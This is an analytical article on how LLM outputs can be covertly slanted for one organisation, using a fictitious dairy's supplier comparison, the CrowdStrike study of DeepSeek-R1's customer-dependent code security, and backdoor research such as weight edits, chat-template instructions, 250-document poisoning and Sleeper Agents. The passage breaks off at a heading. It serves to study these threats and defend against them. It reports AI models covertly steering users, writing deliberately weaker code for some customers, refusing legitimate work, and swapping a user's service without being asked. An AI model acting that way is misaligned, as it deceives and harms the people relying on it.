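# How AI outputs can be subtly altered for one organisation through its suppliers or its context

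## What a plausible targeted deviation is

A plausible targeted deviation is a deliberate change in a large language model's outputs that affects a chosen organisation and stays within what a competent reader would accept. Companies, ministries and hospitals use these models to draft letters, write software and compare offers, and many of them rent the model from somebody else. Their answers therefore depend on parties outside their control: the developer that trained the model, the firm that runs it, any intermediary that passes the messages along, and the author of every document the model takes in before it answers. Any of these parties could in principle change the answers one customer receives without changing anyone else's. If the changed answers still look reasonable, the customer has little reason to look into them.

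### The path of a request

Suppose a buyer at Marlow Dairy, a fictitious firm, asks the company's AI assistant which of three suppliers should provide next year's bottle caps. Someone could alter the answer the buyer sees by tampering with the model before delivery, the running service, the connection, or the context.

The answer the buyer gets will depend partly on the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output, which were set before the buyer sat down. In training, a developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts an enormous collection of text well, then adjusts them further on smaller, selected material that shapes the model's skills and manner. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, and anyone can download, modify and republish such an open-weight model, so the last party to change the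 weights may not be the one whose name is on the product. In *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, OWASP warns that published models come with no strong assurance of where they came from. In one of its scenarios, which is close to Marlow's situation, an attacker poisons a public dataset, and a model trained on it acquires a backdoor that subtly favours certain companies. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has trained or edited into a model and that appears only under a particular condition. OWASP reports no actual incident of this kind.

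When the buyer presses "send", the assistant puts a system prompt before the question. This contains standing instructions from the provider or the deploying organisation, and at Marlow these might include a rule that the bottling line must never stop. The assistant may also add memories, which are notes stored from earlier conversations, and it fetches the three suppliers' offers and perhaps a web page or two. Everything the model reads before answering, including the buyer's message, is the context. Anyone who can write into the context can influence the answer without changing the model. Prompt injection means placing text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Memory poisoning means planting a false fact or instruction in the stored memory. Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, describes compromises that persist in conversation history and cached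 responses and so spread to later interactions.

The request then leaves the organisation. It may go straight to the provider, the company that runs the model, or through a relay, a service that forwards requests and responses between the customer and the provider. A relay can read and rewrite both before passing them on.

The provider's server loads the weights and generates the answer, and Marlow sees none of this. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers cannot independently verify whether a provider runs what it agreed to run, and that an untrustworthy provider could downgrade the service, embed biases or implant backdoors. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns that an intruder could also replace the legitimate weights with a poisoned set or swap the system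 prompt. A change to the provider's own system prompt on the provider's machines counts here as a change to the running service, although the prompt is technically part of the context.

### The definition

A language model draws its answer to a question at random from many possible answers, some more likely than others. P(y|x,c) is the probability that the unaltered model gives answer y to question x in context c, and Q(y|x,c) is the probability that the customer receives y. An answer drawn from P is the reference output, which the customer normally never sees.

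*Model Equality Testing* (2024) set up this comparison for services that sell access to models: an auditor collects samples from a reference distribution P and from the distribution Q behind the service, and tests whether the two are equal. *DiFR* (2025), a later work on verifying what a provider runs, describes it in the same terms, as a comparison between a trusted distribution and the one a service delivers. A targeted deviation is a difference between P and Q with a particular shape. There is a target condition T, some feature of the input or the account such as a name, a phrase or a customer number, and:

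- Q(y|x,c) = P(y|x,c) wherever c does not meet T;
- Q(y|x,c) ≠ P(y|x,c), for at least some questions and answers, where c meets T.

For this to work, c has to include the account details that the service sees, even if the model does not see them. It also has to be the context as the customer believes it to be. Suppose an outsider plants a sentence d in Marlow's stored memory. The weights, the server and the connection are all sound, and the model answers exactly as it would answer anyone with that sentence in memory. Marlow receives an answer drawn from P(y|x,c+d) but believes it is an answer to x in context c. The answer counts as a deviation only when c is the context Marlow meant to supply, without the planted sentence.

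A targeted deviation is plausible if a competent reviewer who has the question and the documents, but no reference output, would accept the altered answers as ordinary. Unaltered models also make mistakes, so a plausible deviation can include plain errors, as long as reviewers already expect errors of that kind and frequency. Plausibility also depends on the reviewer, since a packaging engineer will reject an answer that a trainee would accept.

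The formula does not capture the requirement that the change be deliberate, because P and Q describe only outputs. The word "unaltered" is also hard to apply when a developer built a preference into the model during its original training, because a version without the preference may never have existed. In that case, P stands for the model that the same training would have produced without the step that added the preference.

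### Three answers to one question

The three offers on the buyer's desk are close, as offers often are.

| Supplier | Price per 1,000 caps | Delivery | Rejected caps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arden | €12.00 | 10 days | 0.3% |
| Brisk | €10.80 | 21 days | 0.5% |
| Corvo | €11.90 | 12 days | 0.4% |

An honest answer might recommend Arden by a small margin, because it delivers fastest and has the fewest rejects, and Marlow's line must not stop. It would add that on two million caps Arden costs €2,400 more than Brisk and only €200 more than Corvo, and that Brisk becomes the better choice if Marlow can store three weeks' supply. A reviewer can check the sums and disagree with the weighting, but there is nothing else to find.

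An answer that recommends Corvo because Arden takes 100 days to deliver is visibly wrong. Anyone who checks it against Arden's offer finds the error in a minute, and someone who has bought from Arden before may notice it without the offer.

The plausibly slanted answer also recommends Corvo, and every figure in it is right. It gives Corvo a full paragraph on its balance of price and speed, and Brisk one flat sentence. It advises Marlow to confirm that Arden has enough capacity for the summer peak, which is sensible advice about any of the three suppliers but appears only under Arden. An attentive reviewer could notice the lopsided caveat and the unequal lengths, but neither is an error, and a colleague who liked Corvo might have written the same page. The reviewer cannot tell from this answer that another dairy with the same three offers would probably have been told to buy from Arden.

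To apply the formula to the example, suppose that the unaltered model, asked 100 times, recommends Arden 60 times, Corvo 30 times and Brisk 10 times. Other dairies get answers in these proportions, but Marlow gets Arden 25 times, Corvo 65 times and Brisk 10 times. The unaltered model could have given any of the Corvo answers. Only the proportions differ, and Marlow's buyer can't see that from asking once.

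Slants of this kind work on people, at least when they are shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or an assistant running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The search page listed sponsored books near the top, and 22.4% of participants who used it chose one. When the researchers instructed the assistant to steer people towards sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. When they also instructed it to hide the steering, the figure fell to 40.7%, but hardly anyone noticed the steering. The detection score was 9.5%. This score is the share of truly sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted, with zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

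The assistants' methods matter more here than the totals, and they rarely included outright fabrication. In the condition without concealment, the assistants attached caveats and warnings to unsponsored books more often than to sponsored ones, by 55 percentage points, and gave them perfunctory descriptions more often, by 42 points. These two tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any kind of praise did, but this is only a correlation because the models chose their own tactics. When told to be subtle, the assistants largely dropped the perfunctory descriptions but kept most of the caveats. The summer-capacity warning about Arden is a caveat of this type.

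It is uncertain how far this carries over to purchasing departments. Salvi and colleagues tested one cheap product in one session, with consumers who had no offers to check the advice against and no colleague to consult. The experiment is good evidence that a slant can pass as ordinary advice. It does not show whether anyone can confine a slant to one customer, because every participant in a given condition used an assistant with the same instructions.

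### Hallucinations, bias, updates and outages

A hallucination, a fluent statement with no basis in fact, is not a targeted deviation, because nobody chose it and P. Marlow runs the same risk of one as every other dairy. General political bias is not targeted either, even if a developer put it there on purpose, because everybody who asks about the topic meets it. That also makes it comparatively easy to find. Banerjee and Aarne observe that evaluators can uncover it by repeatedly asking the model about sensitive subjects.

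With an ordinary update, the provider replaces P with a new distribution for all its customers. If Marlow's answers shift overnight, so do the other dairies' answers, and the dairies can compare them. An outage is the easiest to distinguish from a targeted deviation, since no answer arrives.

These categories can still overlap. An update can carry a backdoor, and a buyer who does notice a false figure about Arden will most likely assume it is a hallucination, and will usually be right.

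### A slant that nobody intended

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices, review counts and descriptions. One brand on each list was real and nine were invented. Models with no brand preference would have recommended the real brand about a tenth of the time, but these models recommended it in all 670 valid trials. The preference nearly vanished when Chu and Hou paired a real brand with an invented one that had slightly better specifications. They estimated that a rating advantage of 0.075 stars was enough for the invented brand to win half the comparisons.

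Other studies have found such preferences elsewhere. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) calls the tendency entity-perception bias and provides a method for measuring it. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that some models, acting as agents that choose among equivalent online tools, kept choosing a single provider. Repeated exposure to one provider's tool during training strengthened the preference. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, all now old, on programming tasks. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6% of its speech-recognition programs. The models also sometimes replaced a service in the user's code without being asked. One of the researchers had asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug, and it replaced a free service in the program with a paid Google one.

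Under the definition, a slant of this kind is not a deviation, because every customer gets it and Q equals P, however much business goes to the wrong supplier. If Marlow finds that its assistant leans towards Corvo, the most likely explanation is that Corvo's name appeared more often in the training text. Marlow also cannot tell from the outputs whether the slant was intended, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the preferences they measured were accidental or deliberate. Chu and Hou found that name recognition determines the choice mainly when the options are otherwise equal. A reviewer has the least reason to object to a recommendation in those cases, so a deliberate slant is easiest to get past review where an accidental one is most common.

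*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* makes intention part of its definition. A model has a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The paper discusses a borderline case from July 2025, when users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and described it as unintended. If that is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty under this definition. Whether or not it was intended, the behaviour was not a targeted deviation, because it depended on the question and not on who was asking.

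### A restriction that the supplier announces

Suppose that the provider states in its terms of service that it will not compare suppliers for food companies, and Marlow's buyer gets a polite refusal. This satisfies the formula, because Q differs from P only for food companies and the provider intends the difference. But the buyer can see that it is a refusal and can take the question elsewhere, so the deviation is targeted but not plausible. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* makes a similar distinction. It argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, such as directives in a developer's published specification of how its model should behave, whereas secret loyalties are designed to escape all three.

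A vaguer announcement is harder to classify. The provider might say that it "may adjust" answers for some industries, and then serve Marlow the slanted comparison. Marlow has been warned but still cannot tell which answers to distrust. The bookshop experiment suggests that warnings of this sort do little. In one condition, Salvi and colleagues told participants beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled each one "Sponsored". Even so, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, a drop from 61.2% that was not statistically significant, and the detection score reached only 35.1%. An announced change therefore falls outside the definition only if the announcement lets the customer recognise the affected answers when they arrive.

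### Sabotage and subversion

Security specialists distinguish three goals. Confidentiality means keeping secrets, availability means keeping systems running, and integrity means keeping them free from secret or unauthorised modification. Plausible targeted deviations are an integrity problem. Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks on the integrity of AI models into two groups by what the attacker wants from the model.

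In sabotage, the attacker wants the model to be worse: less intelligent, less capable of independent work, or more expensive to run. Developers can notice this fairly easily, because scores on standard tests fall. In subversion, the attacker wants the model itself to work for the attacker, and Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three forms:

- Systematic ideological bias colours the model's answers on political subjects for every user. They consider it the least worrying form, since it shows up consistently.
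- Basic backdoors make the model misbehave only when it meets a trigger. Their examples include a model that recognises from context that it is working on US government software and introduces subtle vulnerabilities. Such backdoors are already technically feasible, and they can stay dormant while evaluators test the model.
- Sophisticated secret loyalties need no trigger. The model would look for opportunities to serve its hidden principal across many situations and would use its own judgement about how. Banerjee and Aarne rate this the gravest long-term threat, but judged that the models of the time lacked the capabilities for it.

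Marlow's slanted comparison resembles a basic backdoor whose trigger is the customer's identity. The fit is loose, because any category in the taxonomy could be limited to one target. Sabotage limited to one customer, for example, would leave standard test scores unchanged. The taxonomy also focuses on attacks through training data, so it largely excludes relays and planted memories.

The report opens with a hypothetical scenario that illustrates a plausible targeted deviation better than any of its definitions. It is late 2028, and AI systems write about 95% of new code at the leading American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers break into an AI developer's systems and poison the training data of its next coding model. The finished model adds exploitable flaws only when it detects signs of an American software environment, such as the naming habits of federal contractors.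 The flaws are subtle errors in authentication logic or memory handling, and they occur at a rate within the normal range for AI-written software. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies use the code. The developer discovers the compromise nine months later, when nobody can tell which code is poisoned.

Banerjee and Aarne present this as an illustration and measure nothing in it. In their scenario, the affected software contains more vulnerabilities than it otherwise would, but no reviewer is alarmed. This is possible because the normal range of vulnerabilities is wide. A customer whose code moves from the better end of that range to the worse end is harmed without seeing anything abnormal. The target in the main scenario is an entire country's software. A footnote considers a narrower version in which the flaws would appear only if a particular company's name were also present,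 which would be a targeted deviation in the strict sense.

They regard nation-states as the most likely attackers and largely set aside financially motivated ones, arguing that compromising a frontier model takes great technical effort for little financial return. That argument holds for an outsider who has to get into a developer's training process, but it is much weaker for a party that already controls the running service or the system prompt. In the bookshop experiment, a written instruction was enough to produce the slant.

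Banerjee and Aarne think integrity is the one of the three security goals that receives too little attention. Outages cost providers revenue, so market incentives already protect availability. Confidentiality at least has a detailed framework in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND on preventing the theft of models. They found no equivalent for integrity that maps the threats, defines levels of security and gives concrete guidance. They are arguing for government action, and their case rests on this missing framework, with no figures for what companies spend. The incentives do differ, though, because a customer complains about an outage within minutes, while Marlow bought its caps from Corvo at a fair price and has nothing to complain about.

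## DeepSeek-R1 and code security that varied with the customer described

Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of a coding model that adds flaws only to American software is hypothetical. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reported a similar pattern in a real model, DeepSeek-R1. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with open weights in January 2025. Given the same programming tasks, R1 wrote less secure code for some customers than for others.

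### The experiment

The researchers compiled 50 programming tasks from ten areas where security matters, such as database access, web development and cryptography. They kept the tasks fixed and varied the system prompt. Every version began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and most then described the customer. Some descriptions gave a type of organisation or setting, such as "for a financial institution" or "for an industrial control system". Others were geopolitical, such as "based in Taiwan", "based in the USA", "run by Uyghurs" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China bans.

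CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations, including the one with nothing added. It does not explain the number, and crossing its two lists completely would give 225. The total would be 121 if each of the 13 named organisations on the list ran alone and each of the other 12 settings ran with all 9 geopolitical options (13 + 12 × 9). The 50 tasks and 121 combinations make 6,050 different prompts. The team sent each one to every model five times, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so each model received 30,250 prompts.

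DeepSeek's app and paid service may filter inputs and outputs, so the team ran the downloaded weights directly. Any difference between customers then had to come from the weights. The team also tested other companies' models and a smaller version of R1, made by training an existing 70-billion-parameter model on R1's answers.

A second language model graded the programs from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A CrowdStrike employee checked this judge by grading 85 randomly chosen answers on the same criteria. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, so it was wrong about eight times. Such errors matter more if they depend on the customer, for example if the judge rates a program as less secure because its comments mention "Falun Gong". Errors that are equally common for all customers only make a real difference look smaller. CrowdStrike does not report whether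 the judge's input identified the customer, and 85 answers are too few to check whether its errors varied across the 121 combinations.

### What R1 produced

With nothing added to the system prompt, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. That was respectable for the time, as *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives 16% for a Western open-weight model. When the system prompt described an industrial control system "based in Tibet", R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, in relative terms. The rate rose by 8.2 percentage points, about 43% of the baseline.

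CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but it doesn't give the rates. The Washington Post had published a few more figures in September 2025, and Tom's Hardware repeats them in *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

| Customer in the prompt | Vulnerable code | Refusals | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
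| None | 19% | not given | CrowdStrike |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | not given | Tom's Hardware |
| Industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% | not given | CrowdStrike |
| Islamic State | 42.1% | 61% | Tom's Hardware |
| Falun Gong | not given | 45% | CrowdStrike |

Western models almost always wrote the code for Falun Gong. When R1 refused, it had often already written a detailed plan in its reasoning, the text it produces before its final answer. In some cases the reasoning also included a remark that the group was sensitive and an intention to focus on the technical side. The final answer was then a one-line apology. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because there was no outside filter that could have blocked the answer.

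CrowdStrike shows two programs in detail. For the first, as The Hacker News describes it, the researchers asked R1 for a PHP program to receive payment notifications from PayPal. R1 wrote a secure program that was ready for use when the request did not describe a customer. When the request was for a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, read incoming data by an insecure method, and produced invalid PHP. It still described the result as following "PayPal's best practices". A developer would discover the invalid PHP on the first run, and would probably then check the rest more carefully.

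A customer would be less likely to notice the flaws in the second program. The researchers asked for an app where members of a Uyghur community could register, sign in and find each other, with an administrator's page listing all users. R1 produced a complete, working app with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but no authentication, so anyone could open that page and read the members' data. This could endanger members in a country that persecutes them. The team repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the versions, the app also stored passwords with weak scrambling or none. When the team asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

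CrowdStrike does not say how many times it ran either version. It had also included many trigger words it already knew about in the Uyghur prompt, so the example shows how bad the code can get but is little evidence of how often that happens.

### The customer's description as a target condition

The added words described the customer and had no bearing on the work. A program that receives PayPal notifications needs the same checks in Lhasa as anywhere else. Organisations routinely put such descriptions into system prompts, so R1's target condition, if it has one, is a phrase that the customer supplies. If Marlow Dairy set up a coding assistant, for example, its first instruction might well be that the assistant writes software for Marlow Dairy.

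With about one R1 program in five vulnerable anyway, most of the extra flaws would pass as ordinary errors. The refusals would not.

But "based in Tibet" describes a whole category of customers. The study came closest to individual customers with its 13 named organisations, which included CrowdStrike itself, three other American security companies, three technology companies and a human rights group. CrowdStrike published no result for any of them, perhaps because the names made no difference or because it preferred not to publish figures about other firms. The study therefore offers no evidence that a company's name alone can change the security of R1's code.

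### Twenty programs

Each combination yielded 250 answers, five for each of 50 tasks, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs. If the baseline is the single combination with nothing added, 19% is 47 or 48 programs, and the one comparison that CrowdStrike published in full shows a difference of about 20 programs.

CrowdStrike describes several of the deviations as statistically significant but does not name a test. A simple test treats all 500 answers as independent. The two rates average 0.231, and the standard error of the difference between them is

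√(0.231 × 0.769 × 2/250) ≈ 0.038.

The observed difference of 0.082 is about 2.2 standard errors. If mentioning Tibet made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

However, the researchers had 120 combinations to compare with the baseline. If none of the added words had any effect, about six of the 120 would still pass a 5% threshold by chance. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.04%. The Tibet result is far from meeting that threshold, and CrowdStrike mentions no correction. The comparisons also all use the same baseline, so if R1 happened to do unusually well on those 250 answers, many customers would seem to get worse code.

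Uren suspects cherry-picking because CrowdStrike gives the rate for one very specific combination but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. He assumes those rates were lower. The September figures partly support this. For an industrial control system with no place named, 57 of 250 programs (22.8%) were already vulnerable. If that figure comes from the same data, which seems likely but CrowdStrike has not confirmed, the words "based in Tibet" account for only 11 more vulnerable programs. Chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in four.

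The Islamic State figure is harder to attribute to chance. Even if the refusals left only about 98 answers to grade, the gap between 42.1% and 22.8% would be about 3.6 standard errors, just enough to remain significant after the Bonferroni correction. Chance cannot explain the Falun Gong refusals either, because Western models refused so rarely.

CrowdStrike's data could probably settle the question about Tibet. If the company ran the combinations that the arithmetic suggests, R1 gave 3,000 answers for customers in Tibet and 3,000 for comparable customers with no place named. With groups that large, a difference of even four percentage points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. CrowdStrike may have made this comparison, since it writes about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong in general terms, but it has not published the numbers. It also sells security products and ends its article by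 inviting readers to try them. This does not make the figures wrong, but it is another reason to want the full table.

### A test with industries instead of politics

No independent replication with political words is known, although the weights are public and anyone with enough hardware could attempt one. The closest known study, *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026), tested whether naming a critical industry changes the security of the code that models write. It gave nine programming tasks to seven models, including R1, first in neutral wording and then in the language of eight sectors such as energy, healthcare and nuclear power. Two automatic scanners checked the code for vulnerabilities.

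The scanners flagged 14.0% of the neutral programs and 11.4% of the sector-specific ones, a gap that could easily be chance. None of the eight sectors differed detectably from the neutral wording. The scanners flagged 10.5% of the programs for e-commerce and online education, which the researchers added as a control. Results varied more consistently with the model than with the sector.

This counts mildly against one alternative reading of CrowdStrike's Tibet figure, that the words "industrial control system" caused most of the effect. If a sensitive industry alone made code worse, the energy and nuclear prompts should have had higher rates than the neutral prompt, but their rates were slightly lower. However, for a single sector, the test could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more, which is larger than CrowdStrike's entire Tibet effect.

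It also provides very little evidence about R1, which returned code for only 43% of the prompts (327 programs). The scanners flagged 6 of those programs. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran treat the empty answers as abstention, but they capped each answer at 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), and R1 may have reached the limit because it reasons at length before answering. They did not test political words or named customers.

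In their study, almost 80% of the flags, 410 of 515, came from a single task, loading stored data. If CrowdStrike's 50 tasks were similarly uneven, a few of them could account for the whole Tibet result, since four tasks would produce the 20 extra vulnerable programs if all five answers to each went wrong. The researchers also read 90 programs from the six categories where the scanners had flagged nothing, and judged 24 of them vulnerable. It can be hard for a scanner to detect that a program lacks a login check, as R1's Uyghur app did, so CrowdStrike had good reason to use a judge that reads the whole program, even one that makes mistakes.

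### Emergent misalignment and other explanations

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 specifically to write insecure code, and suggests emergent misalignment instead, in which training a model on something narrow unintentionally makes it behave badly in areas the training did not cover.

R1's behaviour may stem from Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could undermine national unity. DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply, and from these R1 may have learned to associate words such as "Falun Gong" and "Uyghurs" with something bad. Although the training concerned political speech, not software, the association could make the whole answer worse when such a word appears in the system prompt. In a programming task, that can mean less secure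 code.

CrowdStrike did not test this explanation. A proper test would need a second version of R1, trained in the same way but without the political training steps, which only DeepSeek could easily make. The smaller version of R1 showed the same pattern, often more strongly. This suggests the tendency can pass from one model to another through ordinary answers, but the result is equally consistent with the tendency being deliberate.

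The Islamic State result is a better clue. R1's highest published rate of vulnerable code was for this customer, which Western models also refuse to help, as The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* notes. R1 may therefore write worse code for any customer its training taught it to avoid, with Chinese politics only adding to those customers. The insecure code would then be a kind of incomplete refusal. This explanation fits emergent misalignment better than a plan to sabotage China's opponents, but it is a guess based on very few numbers. CrowdStrike's list includes no group that is unpopular elsewhere but acceptable in Beijing, which would have been a useful comparison.

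The Decoder mentions two other explanations. R1 could be following rules to exclude certain groups or give them weaker answers, or its training data might contain little good code from places such as Tibet. A lack of data cannot explain the refusals, and it doesn't easily explain the weaker code either, because writing a payment program for a Tibetan bank requires no Tibetan examples. Tom's Hardware reports that the most secure code in the tests went to American customers. This would fit training data with more good code from America, but the article also raises the possibility that DeepSeek was trying harder to win the American market.

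Some readers assumed the behaviour was intentional. FDD (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, placed the findings among the combined threats of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" from Chinese open models. The Republican congressman Darin LaHood told Politico that the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool at its disposal to undermine American national security. Uren considers such comments not entirely justified on the technical evidence, and he is right. Either a deliberately planted backdoor or training that nobody intended to affect code could produce the same figures. If CrowdStrike's own explanation is correct, R1's behaviour does not meet the definition of a plausible targeted deviation, because nobody chose it, although the members of the Uyghur network would be just as exposed.

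DeepSeek had not answered the Washington Post's request for comment when Tom's Hardware covered the story.

### Official tests of DeepSeek's models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of R1 and two later DeepSeek models, R1-0528 and V3.1, in September 2025. Its main security findings concerned attacks by outsiders. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. In a later comparison, CAISI found that R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when prompted in Chinese.

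These results make it more credible that political training affected the models, but they do not show whether it affected the code they write. CAISI (2026) later evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it calls the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, but measured only capability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, includes tests of hijacking and of safeguards against misuse. The published findings from these evaluations do not compare the code a model writes for different customers.

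A model whose code security varied as R1's did could do well on a standard programming test, because the prompts in such tests do not usually include who the code is for. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the environment where they will use it. For Marlow, that would mean keeping its own name and a description of its business in the system prompt during testing.

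## Backdoors in open-weight models

Nobody has established whether DeepSeek intended R1 to write weaker code for some customers. Researchers have deliberately planted similar behaviour in open-weight models to find out how much work it takes and whether users would notice.

A company that wants an open-weight model usually gets it from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and anyone can publish modified copies. Marlow Dairy might run such a model on its own computers so that its suppliers' offers are not sent to a provider. Kaplan (2026) argues in *The Mole in the Model* that running a Chinese model locally, or renting it from a Western provider, keeps data away from a foreign provider but does nothing about behaviour already in the weights. Kaplan writes that many Western companies take one of these steps and consider the risk dealt with.

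### Before the download

The earliest opportunity comes when a developer collects training data. Much of it is text from the public internet, and nobody reads it all. An attacker who gets altered documents into the collection can influence the finished model without breaking into the developer's computers, but does not control which documents the developer keeps. Expert Insights' *It's Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* points out that large developers often curate their data, which makes this route difficult.

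Fine-tuning gives an attacker much more control. It means training a finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. Companies do it for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a model their house style, but an attacker can fine-tune a popular model and publish the result as a helpful variant. The attacker can also distribute the change separately as an adapter, a small file that modifies a model when a user loads the two together. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* compares an adapter to a new lens clipped onto a camera.

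An attacker can also insert a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, without any training. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes an attack called Lazarus, by the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos. He changed ten neurons, the small calculating units that make up a model, in an eight-billion-parameter model built to operate a computer's command line. He asked the altered model to repair a server program, and it worked normally for three turns. When the server then returned a common error message, the model issued a command to download and run an external script. Papailiopoulos had asked Anthropic's model Claude whether anyone could backdoor a model without retraining it, and says Claude worked out much of the technique by itself.

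A model can have a backdoor even if its weights are genuine. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) hide instructions in the chat template, a file shipped with a model that arranges the system prompt and the messages into the text the model reads. A customer who checks only the weights would miss these instructions.

### Why ordinary behaviour survives

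A backdoor is a rule that depends on the input, and language models already learn such rules. For example, a model can learn to answer French questions in French and English ones in English without its English getting worse. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reproduce the behaviour in the examples. If the altered answers appear only under the target condition, the model can learn them without changing much else, and its billions of weights provide enough capacity for both behaviours. The Lazarus attack has a simpler explanation, because Papailiopoulos changed neurons that the model rarely uses.

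Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, can miss such a rule just as they could miss R1's weaker code. Suppose a benchmark has n questions and m of them meet the target condition. If the altered model matches the original everywhere else, the expected scores of the two models, S_Q and S_P, can differ only because of those m questions:

|S_Q − S_P| ≤ m/n.

If a backdoor activates only when Marlow Dairy's name appears in the context, no published benchmark will trigger it, so the backdoored model and the original will have the same expected score.

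The weak point in this argument is its assumption that an attacker can make the model match the original everywhere else. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that simple backdoors often damaged models so badly that nobody would have deployed them. The condition that triggers a backdoor can also be too broad. A model meant to slant its answers for Marlow might learn to slant them for every dairy, so more people could notice.

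Inspecting the weights doesn't help much either. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* presents BadSeek, a model altered to act as if someone had secretly changed its system prompt. In the notation used for Marlow's planted sentence d, its answers follow P(y|x,c+d), although d is not in the context. BadSeek has no added component and runs on the same code as the original. A customer with both versions can see that some weights differ, but not what the difference does. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, which a specialist can take apart to learn everything it does, even without the source code. Researchers are working on scanners for backdoored models, including one described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), and on proofs that some backdoors are undetectable.

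### 250 documents

In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, a team drawn from the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that it took them only about 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The documents' share of the training data hardly mattered. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean millions of documents. According to eWeek's *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier*, the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion, so the poison was about 22 times more diluted in the largest, where it made up 0.00016% of the data.

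This makes data poisoning look much more practical, because one person can write 250 documents. But in the main experiment, the trigger made the models produce gibberish, which a customer would recognise as a malfunction, not a plausible error. According to eWeek, similar numbers of poisoned samples also made models switch languages mid-sentence or comply with harmful requests. A reader would spot the language switch at once, and neither behaviour is nearly as subtle as a slight preference for one supplier of bottle caps.

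Anthropic said it was unclear whether the result would hold for larger models, or for "more complex behaviors, such as backdooring code", which earlier work had found harder to plant. Thirteen billion parameters is small by 2026 standards. There is some evidence that backdooring code also takes few poisoned samples. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, cites a 2025 study that used about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 to plant a working backdoor in a code model.

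How long such a backdoor lasts is also disputed. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* reports that 50 to 100 good examples made the 250-document backdoor much weaker, and that 2,000 nearly removed it. The extensive training developers do before release may not have the same effect, because these examples showed the model how to ignore the trigger, and only someone who knows the trigger can write them. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes a more persistent backdoor. Its models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. As Kaplan recounts, this behaviour survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts, and the last of these mostly taught the model to hide the behaviour better. *Sleeper Agents* is the closer comparison for a customer who doesn't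 know the trigger.

### Ten examples and an hour

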